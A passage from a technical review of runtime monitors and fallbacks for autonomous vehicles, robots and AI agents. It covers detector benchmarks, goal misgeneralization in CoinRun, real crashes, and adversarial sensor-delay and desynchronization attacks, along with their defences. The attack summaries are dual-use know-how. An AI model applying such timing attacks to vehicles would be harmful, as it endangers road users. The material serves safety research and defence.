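| Statistics of a recent window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Density of normal data | 0.730 | 61% | 163 |
| Disagreement among models | 0.720 | 64% | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 67% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
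| Lyapunov divergence | 0.539 | 74% | 262 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

The detector with the best AUROC is also the slowest to raise an alarm, so a team that chose by AUROC alone would get a monitor that is often right but rarely warns in time.

### Why a late reading looks normal

A detector that compares single states with normal data does not flag a delayed reading, because the lander really was at that height, with that speed and tilt, a few steps earlier. If the delay is constant, the change from one reading to the next is also real, and the only error is that readings are paired with the wrong commands.

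Suppose a car brakes from 12.0 to 10.5 metres per second, losing 0.5 at each step, then releases the brake and stays at that speed. If its readings are two steps old, the recorded speed keeps falling for two steps after the release. A model that predicts the next speed from the current speed and command can detect this mismatch. After those two steps, the recorded and actual speeds are both steady, and the mismatch disappears until the command next changes. This may be why the detector that takes commands into account did best on delay, and why even its result was modest.

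The 0.697 comes from one simple simulation with one policy, which received clean numbers instead of camera images. Mittag and colleagues added the delay to the recordings after the flights, so the policy never reacted to old readings. A policy that did react might overcorrect, like the car that wove across its lane. Those swings would make the delay easier to detect, but the vehicle would already be weaving by then.

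A dirty camera lens is hard to detect for a similar reason, since it causes small errors that persist from one image to the next. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) imitated such faults by keeping the amount of noise constant and changing only how each error depended on earlier ones. The prediction-error detector that later led *OOD-RL-Bench* averaged an AUROC of 0.59 when the noise affected the observations. The paper's own detector, which looks for patterns across ten steps, scored between 0.81 and 0.93 on the task of balancing a pole on a cart.

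The ranking reversed when Nasvytis and colleagues made severe changes to the physics of the same task, such as a strong push on the cart. The prediction-error detector then scored 0.90 or more and raised the alarm within three steps, while their own detector scored 0.55 to 0.71. They suggest combining the two. That makes sense, but someone still has to guess which kinds of fault to prepare for, and each added detector brings its own false alarms.

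### Does the alarm prevent accidents?

A detector with a high AUROC may still prevent few accidents. *Can you trust your Agent?* (Haider, Roscher and colleagues, 2024) shows how large the gap between detection and prevention can be.

Their simulated robot arm moves a box to a target and succeeds in 99% of runs under normal conditions. They changed the task in five ways and ran each version 100 times. They counted it as an accident if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres. Accidents occurred in 12% of runs with the box near the table's edge and in 68% of runs with a box that moved by itself.

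The three detectors tested scored well on the usual measure, with average AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.90. But this measure counts a detection at any step of a changed run as correct, even after the box has fallen or in a run that goes well.

Haider and colleagues therefore replayed each accident, stopping the arm earlier each time, to find the last moment at which stopping would still have kept the box from falling. Depending on the change, this was on average 10 to 20 steps before the accident. They counted an alarm as useful only if it came by that moment. On average across the five changes, the detectors gave a useful alarm before 52–65% of accidents and a false alarm in 81–85% of the cases that needed no intervention.

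Stopping the arm could have prevented only 27 of the 68 accidents with the moving box, and the published rates appear to count the other 41 as missed. If so, even a perfect detector would have averaged about 84%. The false alarms are a clearer failure of the detectors. As in Agia's box-closing test, they raised an alarm in nearly all the harmless cases with a larger box or a sphere.

The heavy box poses the same problem as the lunar lander. It weighs 20 times as much as the original, but the robot receives only positions and movements, and a heavy box at rest has the same position as a light one. No detector can tell the two apart until the arm starts to move the box. The best of the three detectors gave a useful alarm before 43% of these accidents and a false alarm in 56% of the harmless cases.

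### The coin that the agent ignored

Detectors can also miss a difference that is plainly in the input. In the video game CoinRun, an agent has to reach a coin, which is always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When researchers move the coin, the agent runs past it to the right-hand wall. The agent has learned a goal that matched the intended one only in training, which is called goal misgeneralization.

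In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask an expert for help when it was uncertain. They tried five measures of how uncertain the agent was about which action to take. The agent did better with any of them than with no help, but it mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Detectors of unusual observations did somewhat better. Asking at random moments clearly beat all five uncertainty measures and roughly matched the best of these detectors.

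To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more monitors on the levels with the moved coin, which would be impossible in practice. The monitor that received the raw image asked for help in 11.4% of steps with the coin in view and never when it was absent. The monitor that received the agent's internal features asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), because it had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often lay. The agent's features apparently contained no information about the coin, much as the maze planner's encoder had dropped the block. The wall had been a sufficient guide during training, so the agent had not needed to represent the coin separately.

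Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* summarises a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026) in which the expert, once asked for help, keeps control for the rest of the level. Two very simple rules did best. Under one, the agent asks when its most likely action has a low probability. Under the other, it asks with the same small probability *q* at every step, whatever it observes. More elaborate detectors, including an ensemble, did not beat deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask.

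The second rule works as a kind of timer. By step *n*, the chance that the agent has asked is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With *q* at 1%, the chance that the agent has asked at least once is 18% after 20 steps and 95% after 300. An agent that finishes quickly therefore rarely asks, while one that is stuck at the wall almost certainly will. But as Plaut points out, this works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun. A car heading for a pedestrian can't wait until its journey has taken unusually long. The result is stronger evidence that the elaborate detectors work poorly than that the timer is a good method.

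### What timestamps and narrower monitors can add

Defenders of monitoring can accept most of this and reply that such tests withhold information that a well-built system would have. Delay is their best example. Eight detectors struggled to find it, but a system with a reliable clock can calculate a reading's age by subtracting its timestamp from the current time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends logging the age of every observation to diagnose this fault.

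This is a good reply and is consistent with the proof, because the clock is a second source of information. But the sensor has to timestamp the reading when it takes it. If a later module adds the timestamp on arrival, the reading's calculated age leaves out the delay before that point.

A system also cannot tell from a timestamp alone whether an observation's age will affect its performance. *Homeward* (2026) tested robot policies on observations a quarter of a second old, and their success rates fell by 15 to 48 percentage points. But in the earlier delay tests, 200 milliseconds made little difference to an arm reaching towards a nearly still target. Designers therefore need a different age limit for each task.

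When no sensor measures a variable, the system has no equivalent of a timestamp to reveal the gap. The textbook suggests testing for this fault before deployment by supplying the variable's true value in simulation and comparing the policy's behaviour with and without it. Engineers can run this test for grip or temperature, but not for a variable they haven't thought of.

Another approach is to narrow the monitor's job. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) trains a lightweight monitor on the internal activations of a vision-language-action model to detect when the robot is unlikely to finish its task. A harmless change of scene should affect such a monitor less than it affected the detectors in the box-moving tests. But the monitor can use only the information in the activations, and CoinRun shows that a trained agent may not represent what matters.

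Language models carry some information about their own errors, which is somewhat encouraging. Plaut and colleagues gave 15 of them multiple-choice questions and found that the probability a model assigned to its chosen answer helped to predict whether that answer was right, especially in more capable models. In chat models the probabilities were poorly calibrated, so an answer with 90% probability was not right 90% of the time, but answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be right. However, these questions contained all the information needed to answer them, which an aliased observation does not.

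### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The remaining disagreement is about faults that leave a weak trace in the system's inputs. A simulation could measure how much of that trace the system can use in time to respond. It would have to delay the readings while the policy is acting, so that the policy reacts to old ones. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for testing reinforcement learning, already simulates late observations, late actions and irregular control steps in this way. The test should also include changes that no sensor registers directly, such as the heavy box.

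The same monitor would then run in several versions. The first would receive only observations and commands, the next would also get timestamps, and another would get one extra sensor. A last version would receive the true state, to show how well a monitor could possibly do. *ATLAS* (2026) uses a reference of this kind when it tests whether an unfamiliarity score predicts that a planner will fail. Every version would have the same fallback and the same allowance of alarms, and so would a rule that raises alarms at random. The researchers would count accidents prevented and tasks lost, using the replay method of Haider and colleagues to decide which alarms came in time.

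If the first version prevented nearly as many accidents as the one with the true state, the defenders would be right that ordinary inputs are enough for most purposes. If it did no better than random alarms until it received a timestamp or another sensor, engineers should spend their money on those first. The proof already settles the case of the heavy box at rest. Delay and gradual drift are more interesting because both leave a trace in the record, and none of these studies shows how much of that trace arrives early enough to act on.

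## What should a system do once it knows it cannot see?

Even an alarm that comes in time helps only if the fallback is safer than carrying on, and a fallback can cause harm of its own. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real once the alarm has sounded, *B* the harm that the fallback would then prevent, and *C* the average harm that the fallback causes. The fallback is worth using if

$$pB > C$$

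Suppose one moment in a hundred is dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of those moments but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. When the alarm sounds, the danger is real about 15% of the time, so to do more good than harm, the fallback has to cause less than about 15% of the harm it would prevent. If only one moment in a thousand is dangerous, the limit drops to about 1.8%. A lower alarm threshold catches more dangers but usually makes each alarm less reliable, so the fallback has to be gentler.

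| Fallback | What must be true for it to be safe |
|---|---|
| Stop and stay put | The system endangers nobody by standing there, and others can avoid it until it moves or someone removes it |
| Slow down | The system can stop within the distance it can still see, and a lower speed reduces the danger |
| Pull over | The whole path to the kerb is clear, including the space under the car |
| Replan on fresh data | New observations still arrive, or the system can correct for their age |
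| Hand over to a driver | The driver is alert and gets the warning early enough to act |
| Ask a remote person | The person can see the decisive fact and answers correctly, and the system is safe while it waits |

The shields that left simulated aircraft stuck in effect chose the first row without checking its condition.

The comparison also applies to software agents. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* describes monitors that halt an agent or refer the matter to a person. It argues that the need for such controls depends on the stakes, the agent's tools and memory, and whether anyone can undo its actions. Halting an agent just before it deletes a set of records only causes a delay, but halting it halfway through moving them may leave two incomplete copies.

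### Late images and frozen cameras

In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several fallbacks on the same faults. ActFovea is a program that checks a trained robot policy's images and actions and can change either without retraining the policy. They used the model π0 on 40 LIBERO tasks, with 50 trials per task. To simulate delay, they kept both camera views three frames behind the arm's measured position.

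| Response to late images | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 76.2% |
| Limit and smooth the movements | 70.2% |
| Replan more often | 70.7% |
| Hold still while timestamps are old | 0% |
| ActFovea | 86.0% |

Without any delay, the unprotected policy succeeded in about 93% of trials. Three of the four fallbacks therefore did worse than ignoring the delay.

The timestamp rule correctly detected that the images were old and paused the arm. But the delay lasted the whole trial, so no fresh image arrived to end the pause, and the arm never finished a task. Without the pause, it would have had a 76% chance of success, because the policy could still do most of the tasks with slightly old images.

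Replanning more frequently failed for a different reason, because each new plan started from an image just as late as the last. The same rule worked well when the images were current and the researchers disturbed the planned movements instead, reaching 89.9% against 90.1% for ActFovea.

ActFovea first estimates the image delay. It uses the joint sensors and recent commands to calculate where the gripper should appear in the image. If the gripper appears where it was a few frames ago, the image is probably late. ActFovea can then shift the image to bring the gripper closer to its expected position. It gives the policy the original image or an edited one, and checks the direction, size and smoothness of the resulting action chunk. If doubt remains, the arm makes smaller movements or carries out fewer of them before the policy plans again.

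Most of the benefit depended on checking the actions. Without that check, the success rate under delay was 78.5%, barely above the unprotected policy's. It was 80.5% without fault-type identification and 84.0% without the alternative images.

Suppose a camera should deliver frames 10, 11 and 12 at three successive moments. If it runs three frames late, it delivers frames 7, 8 and 9, which are each three frames old but still show the arm's movement in the right order. If it freezes at frame 7, it delivers that frame each time, so the frame's age grows from three to four to five, and the image shows no movement while the joint sensors register some.

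A still image can mean that the camera has frozen or that the arm has paused. ActFovea therefore considers the timestamps together with whether expected movement is missing, how well the image matches earlier ones, and whether the joints have moved. If it finds strong evidence of a repeated image, or the images stay stale for long enough, it stops trying to recover and holds the arm still. It releases the arm only after enough fresh images have arrived.

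With a frozen camera, all 2,000 ActFovea trials ended in what the paper calls a "timely safe failure". After detection, the arm made an average of two more small movements, compared with 259 with the stopping procedure disabled. The unprotected policy completed 3% of the tasks.

The timestamp rule scored zero safe failures in this test, although it held the arm still in 96.6% of its decisions. Yu and colleagues counted those trials as unprotected because the rule never declared the attempt over. That matters if a declaration would bring a person to fix the camera, but the score makes the rule look more dangerous than it probably was.

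"Safe failure" here means only that the arm nearly stops, and the method gives no guarantee against collisions. The arm may first make one small reverse movement. The gripper keeps its last command, which is sensible if it is holding a glass but not if it has caught someone's finger. Shifting the image corrects mainly for the arm's own movement, which was often enough in LIBERO's mostly still scenes. It would not reveal anything that had entered the scene since the last frame, such as a child stepping into the road.

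### Stopping in a live lane

A robot arm over a table can usually hold still without endangering anyone, but when a car stops on a freeway, its safety depends on every driver who comes up behind it. Suppose a vehicle approaches in the same lane every ten seconds, and one driver in a thousand fails to avoid the stopped car. The chance of a collision is 0.6% after one minute and about 6% after ten. Whether stopping is safe therefore depends on how long the car stays there as well as where it stops.

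Two fatal crashes in October 2025 show the danger of stopping on a freeway. Popa (2026) reports both in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*. On October 6, a truck hit a Tesla Model 3 standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. On October 31, a pickup hit another Model 3 that had stopped on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona, and that driver also died.

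The early news reports did not mention driver assistance. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* connected the Florida crash to one of Tesla's filings with NHTSA by comparing the place, the time and the model of car. In that filing, Tesla lists the car's speed as 0 mph and the status of its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla's filing for the Arizona crash lists the same speed and status.

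It is not known why either car stopped. Tesla redacted the description of each crash and the software version, so the public files do not show whether the system was Autopilot or FSD. Electrek suggests that the Florida car may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, or that the driver may have had a medical emergency while the system held the car in place. The Florida Highway Patrol could not explain the stop, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4*.

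The timing is also uncertain. Carmakers must report a crash if driver assistance was active at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, according to TechRadar's *Tesla Autopilot and FSD face fresh scrutiny after two fatal freeway crashes*, so a report does not establish that the system was still active at impact. The public record does not show whether the software or the driver stopped the car, or whether an alarm came first. The crashes are therefore evidence of the danger of standing in a live lane, but they do not prove that a fallback went wrong.

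Slowing down instead of stopping reduces the risk of being hit from behind, but it works only if a lower speed makes the hazard ahead less dangerous. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo recalled its software in May 2026 because on faster roads a car might slow but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to cross. The car could then drive into standing water and lose control. Slowing gives a car more time to stop, but it still has to stop, because deep water does not become passable at a lower speed.

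### Handing over to a driver

A handover is safe only if the car can keep driving until the driver takes control, or has another fallback if the driver does not respond. Even the four seconds of warning calculated earlier for a stop from 65 mph is enough only if the driver is watching the road.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two crashes in which drivers were not watching. In February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E in hands-free mode hit a stationary Honda at almost 75 mph in the centre lane of a San Antonio freeway. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit one of two stationary cars in Philadelphia at 72 mph, in a work zone with a 45 mph limit. The two crashes killed three people. The investigators found no sign that either driver or either Ford braked or steered away before impact.

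In both cases, the car ahead had swerved around the stationary vehicle moments earlier, so an attentive driver had some chance of avoiding it. The San Antonio driver was distracted by the car's infotainment screen. The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using a phone.

Ford's driver monitoring did not prevent this. A brief glance at the road reset its distraction timer, so a driver could look away repeatedly without an alert. The monitor also couldn't distinguish a driver looking at the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. A car that relies on handing control to its driver therefore has to estimate the driver's state, and that estimate can have blind spots too.

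These drivers had a duty to watch the road throughout and failed to do so. A car therefore cannot assume that the driver is ready merely because its rules require it, though the crashes do not show how many drivers would respond to a clear alarm a few seconds before impact.

### The pull-over in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street, and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over, according to the report that Cruise (2024) commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

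Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined that report with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the sequence.

| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 18.6 mph, and its software registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop with her underneath |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph |
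| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body resists the movement |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect, with the car already moving |
| 5.8 | The software treats the wheel slip as a fault and begins a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The fallback relied on a wrong description of the collision. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose between pulling over and staying put according to who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Pulling over is often sensible after a minor side collision, but if a person is under the car, any movement can injure them further.

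The software did not distinguish these two situations, so it faced an aliasing problem, but staying put was acceptable in both. On a city street with a 25 mph limit, a stopped car would have blocked a lane for a while, which is much less serious than dragging someone. The pull-over was also pointless. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb but did not recognise this because of a location error.

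The car's own inputs contained some of the missing information. The car's body hid much of the woman from the lidar, but a side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. It had also tracked her as a pedestrian before the collision. Even without a better sensor, the car could have been kept still by a rule that forbade movement whenever a recently tracked person had disappeared close to it.

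The industry calls the intended end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term means only a stable stop and does not guarantee the lowest possible risk. He recommends that after a collision a car stay still until the position of every vulnerable road user is clear, and wait briefly for remote help. The Cruise car waited a twentieth of a second before moving again. He suspects that earlier criticism of robotaxis for blocking traffic encouraged designers to keep such stops short.

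It is less certain what the remote staff could have done. Koopman concludes that they seem to have known about the dragging almost immediately, but Fortune (2024) reports that the internal investigation could not establish exactly what they saw. If the car had stayed where it was, they would have had time to find out.

Cruise's accounts call for some caution. Quinn Emanuel investigated the company's dealings with regulators but did not review the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted giving NHTSA a false record about the crash and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. However, the main finding about the fallback is unfavorable to the company and appears in its own recall filing.

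Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have remained stationary. It estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. NHTSA closed its investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and the end of Cruise's operations. In its closing notice, the agency repeated Cruise's statement about the update but reported no independent test of it.

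### The school bus in Austin

A remote person can supply information that the car's software lacks if they see the decisive fact more clearly or interpret it better. Remote help can fail even after the car has stopped safely, as a series of incidents with Waymo cars and school buses shows.

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals and to stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After an August update changed how it predicted other vehicles' behaviour, it sometimes concluded that the waiting car was in the way and drove on, although staying stopped was the right fallback.

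Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025. But the Austin school district recorded 19 illegal passings that school year, according to The Robot Report, including five after Waymo had assured the district that updates would fix the problem.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of another incident, on January 12, 2026. At about 7:55 a.m., a bus in Austin was picking up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

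The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo. Nobody was hurt.

NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause. Its account does not cover why the assistant gave the wrong answer, what images the assistant had, or how the car's software weighed the reply against its own evidence. That weighing matters for the design because one reply may be too little evidence to end a safe stop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car's software was 90% sure the signals were active and that remote assistants answer this question correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is still about 32%. That is far too high to drive past a bus with children nearby, so the car should keep waiting or ask a second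 person.

Waiting for that second answer causes little delay at a school bus, which normally moves on within a few minutes. On a freeway, waiting could be more dangerous than the situation that prompted the question.

Remote help also has limited capacity. If 1,000 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the service needs at least nine people working without a break. If fog raises the rate to ten questions per car per hour, it needs at least 84. Partnership on AI similarly warns that operators of software agents can receive too many alerts to handle if the monitoring is poorly calibrated.

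On November 9, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair in November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The agency will also look for the causes of the later incidents.

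St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging but hard to interpret, because schools close for the summer and a car that passes a stopped bus is cited only if someone records and reports it. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which the car drove past, before and after the repair.

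The query also has to separate the possible causes. The recall corrected the rule about blocking priority vehicles, but the January car drove on after a human assistant gave it a wrong answer. So the repair could have worked as designed while cars kept passing buses for another reason. In that case, Waymo would need to change how it trains its assistants, what they can see, or how much weight the software gives their replies.

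Waymo has recalled its driverless vehicles for ending a stop too early. On November 30, 2026, it announced two recalls, each covering all 4,488 of the vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. One was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled them to. The other followed 11 incidents between October 1 and November 9 in which cars entered closed freeway lanes.

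For now, Waymo is dealing with the closed lanes by keeping its cars off freeways altogether, so they don't need a good fallback there. It can do this because it knows from a map where the freeways are. It can't avoid school buses this way, because they can stop on almost any street.

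## Do the protections hold when someone causes the blind spot on purpose?

Most of the dangers described so far were accidents, and independent accidents rarely coincide. Suppose a car's readings are late at one moment in a hundred, and one moment in a hundred is dangerous. If the two are independent, they coincide once in 10,000 moments. An opponent who can cause the same number of delays can time them all for dangerous moments, which makes the combination a hundred times as common. Calibrated alarm thresholds don't allow for this, because they are set on the assumption that future runs will resemble the recorded ones.

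### Chosen delays and random delays

Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, measured how much harm well-chosen delays can do. The title stands for Split Temporal Adversary, a program that learns by trial and error in a driving simulator. At each step it decides whether to replace one of the car's two inputs with the version from ten steps earlier, and which one. The inputs are the camera image and a set of numbers describing the car's speed and planned route. Each run lasted up to 50 steps, and the program could interfere at up to 30 of them.

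The table shows the share of runs that ended in a collision. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement learning methods, and DARRL is a method designed to resist distorted inputs. All three policies trained on clean, undelayed data. The fourth policy uses a vision-language model.

| Interference | PPO | SAC | DARRL | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8% | 2.8% | 2.8% | 2% |
| Random delays, one input | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
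| Random delays, both inputs | 12.0% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 2% |
| Noise designed to mislead | 16.8% | 16.8% | 32.2% | 2% |
| Chosen delays | 35.6% | 18.2% | 18.6% | 62% |

For PPO, delays chosen by the program caused more than twice as many collisions as the strongest alternative, with 18% fewer interventions. Random delays to one input did no measurable harm. The program's advantage came from choosing which input to delay as well as when. It still interfered at about 24 steps per run, so the disturbances were not rare.

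The vision-language policy shows most clearly that resistance to noise does not carry over to delay. Noise designed by an attacker left its collision rate at 2%, but delays chosen by an attacker raised it to 62%. Noise harmed DARRL more than delay did, and the two harmed SAC about equally, so a team has to test for both. Xiong and Chang used one simulated town in clear weather and tested no defence.

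They also derive a limit on how far a delay can change the policy's action:

$$\lVert \pi(\tilde{o}_t)-\pi(o_t)\rVert \le L\,\lVert o^{(m)}_{t-k}-o^{(m)}_t\rVert$$

Here *õ* is the observation with input *m* delayed by *k* steps, and *L* is the policy's sensitivity to changes in its input. A delay barely changes the action on an empty, straight road at constant speed, because the old and new inputs are nearly the same. When a vehicle pulls out, they differ a lot, so the same delay can change the action much more.

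### Why fused sensors depend on shared timing

Many driving systems fuse camera and lidar data into one description of the scene. The two sensors record at different rates, so few readings come from exactly the same instant. The fusion software pairs each camera frame with the lidar scan whose timestamp is closest, and accepts the pair if the gap is within a set tolerance.

If a lidar scan and a camera image were taken at different times, they show a moving vehicle in different places. When two cars approach each other at 50 km/h each, the distance between them shrinks by 2.8 metres in a tenth of a second, so a lidar scan that is a tenth of a second older than the image shows the oncoming car 2.8 metres farther away.

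Shahriar, Barat and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving*, measured the effect of delaying sensor data from recorded drives. Delaying the lidar by one frame, about a tenth of a second, reduced the MVXNet model's car-detection score from 84.1 to 9.7 out of 100. Delaying the camera made almost no difference. A model that tracks vehicles over time depended more on the camera, and a three-frame camera delay cut its tracking accuracy by 73%. Protecting only one sensor's timing would therefore leave some functions exposed.

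They also fed old lidar data to a complete driving system in a simulator. In one case the car failed to detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on. In another it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. They did not test the attack on a real vehicle, and an attacker would need access to the car's internal network.

Also in 2025, *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks*, by Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, compared four fusion designs. The table shows the share of vehicles each design detected under a 200-millisecond delay, as the test car turned left past parked cars at about 30 km/h.

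| What the design combines | No delay | Camera late | Lidar late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data (early fusion) | 94% | 94% | 91% |
| Features from each sensor | 96% | 91% | 2% |
| Finished detections | 98% | 5% | 1% |
| One sensor's data, filtered by the other's | 85% | 8% | 3% |

The scoring rule makes some of these drops look worse than they are. A detection counted only if the predicted box and the true box overlapped by more than half of their combined volume. If the boxes are identical but one is shifted lengthwise, the detection fails once the shift exceeds a third of the length, or 1.5 metres for a 4.5-metre car. At 30 km/h the test car covers 1.7 metres in 200 milliseconds, so a parked car can count as missed even though the system placed it less than two metres from its true position. The error is far more serious on a motorway, where two approaching cars can get 11 metres closer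 in that time.

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that early fusion is probably more resilient, because the model can use all the raw data to compensate for a late sensor. But they tested only one early-fusion model, so the resilience may be specific to that model. MVXNet's performance collapsed in the other study, and it is also an early-fusion design.

Designers also need to know how much mismatch their system can tolerate. *Alignment Sets for Sensor Fusion* (Kuhse, Günzel and colleagues, 2026) describes a way for them to specify which readings belong together, and reports that this gives more accurate estimates of that tolerance.

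### What a timestamp cannot prove

A timestamp is only a claim about when a sensor took a reading. Let *u* be the true time of capture and *t* the time on the label. The fusion software accepts a camera frame *C* and a lidar scan *L* if

$$|t_C - t_L| \le \tau$$

where *τ* is the tolerance. What matters for safety is the true gap, |*u*<sub>C</sub> − *u*<sub>L</sub>|, which the software cannot measure. Suppose the camera took a frame at 10.0 seconds, and the lidar took a scan at 9.8 seconds that carries the label 10.0. The software calculates a gap of zero, but the true gap is 0.2 seconds.

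Checking each reading on its own doesn't help, because a delayed scan is still a real scan. A digital signature can prove that the lidar produced the scan and that nobody has altered it, but not that the scan is recent. Even a signed timestamp is reliable only if the clock that supplied it is. Finkenzeller and colleagues therefore assumed in their tests that all data were authentic and intact, and the delays still caused the damage shown above.

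Both research groups recommend authenticated time, which protects the messages that synchronize the clocks as well as the readings themselves. Shahriar and colleagues also recommend hardware clocks and several independent time sources. Neither group tested these measures, which would make false timestamps much harder to produce. However, an opponent who controls the unit that applies and signs timestamps could still give a false time a valid signature.

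Some delays leave the timestamp correct. In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that an attacker outside the car can slow its perception by overloading the software with false objects. The attack added an average delay of 2.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 35 metres. In driving simulators, the attack caused the intended failure in 97% of cases on average. Xiong and Chang cite that figure as a collision rate, but it also includes failures to obey stop signs.

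An age check would work here because the image's timestamp is still correct. But the opponent could still force the car into its fallback at a place of their choosing. Stopping in a live lane is already dangerous at a random location, and the opponent could pick a more dangerous one.

*ConfuSense* (2025) describes a similar dependence in drones, whose flight control can become unstable if an opponent interferes with the sensors and the readings become outdated.

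### Checking one sensor against another

If the labels can't be trusted, a monitor can compare the contents of the inputs. A camera frame and a lidar scan from the same instant should show the same scene, so a mismatch can reveal delays that detectors that check one input at a time tend to miss.

*Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving* describes such a monitor, AION. It trains a network to give matching camera frames and lidar scans similar encodings, then compares the last few frames with the last few scans. Normally each frame is most similar to the scan at the same position in the sequence. If the lidar falls behind, the best matches shift to other positions and the alarm score rises. The check takes about 3 milliseconds.

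With one sensor delayed, AION's average AUROC was about 0.95. When both streams froze together, it dropped to 0.13 on one set of recordings and 0.10 on another. Values this far below 0.5 mean the monitor rated the frozen scenes as more normal than ordinary driving. The two streams still matched each other, but both were out of date.

Reversing the score would catch the frozen streams, but it would also raise an alarm whenever the car stood still in a quiet street, because the streams don't change then either. The paper suggests adding motion sensors. If the wheels are turning while the camera and lidar show no movement, something is wrong. An attacker would then have to make the motion readings match the frozen streams too.

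Shahriar and colleagues built a similar detector. Its AUROC on two sets of recordings was 0.97 and 0.99 when the disturbance was constant. It fell to 0.92 and 0.88 when the disturbance was random, because random shifts sometimes leave the streams briefly aligned. They warn that such detectors may fail against adaptive attacks. Both monitors were tested on fixed patterns of delay, not against an opponent that had learned what sets off the alarm. Xiong and Chang's program is adaptive in this sense, but the policies it interfered with had no monitor.

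### Training and memory under attack

Training with delays, one of the repairs described earlier, has also not been tested in this way. This training usually uses fixed or random delays, so the policy learns to do well on average, but an opponent looks for the cases where it does badly. If the policy takes the age of its image as an input, a false timestamp also makes it compensate for the wrong age. Engineers could instead train a policy against delays chosen to make it fail, but none of these studies has done so.

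Memory can also give an opponent more opportunities to interfere, because a system that rebuilds the hidden state from earlier observations relies on every one of them. In *Spatiotemporal Attacks for Embodied Agents*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied agents that explore a simulated house and answer questions about it. The researchers altered the appearance of objects the agent passed, such as a sofa and a laptop. In their example, the agent then gave the wrong answer when asked which room a chessboard was in.

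### Software agents that act on an old page

Software agents can act on stale observations too. Suppose an agent reads a document, finds nothing confidential, and then shares it. If someone edits the document after the agent reads it but before the agent shares it, the agent shares text it has never read. Security engineers have long known this fault in ordinary programs as "time of check to time of use". Language models make the gap between check and use much longer, because the agent may reason for several seconds before it acts.

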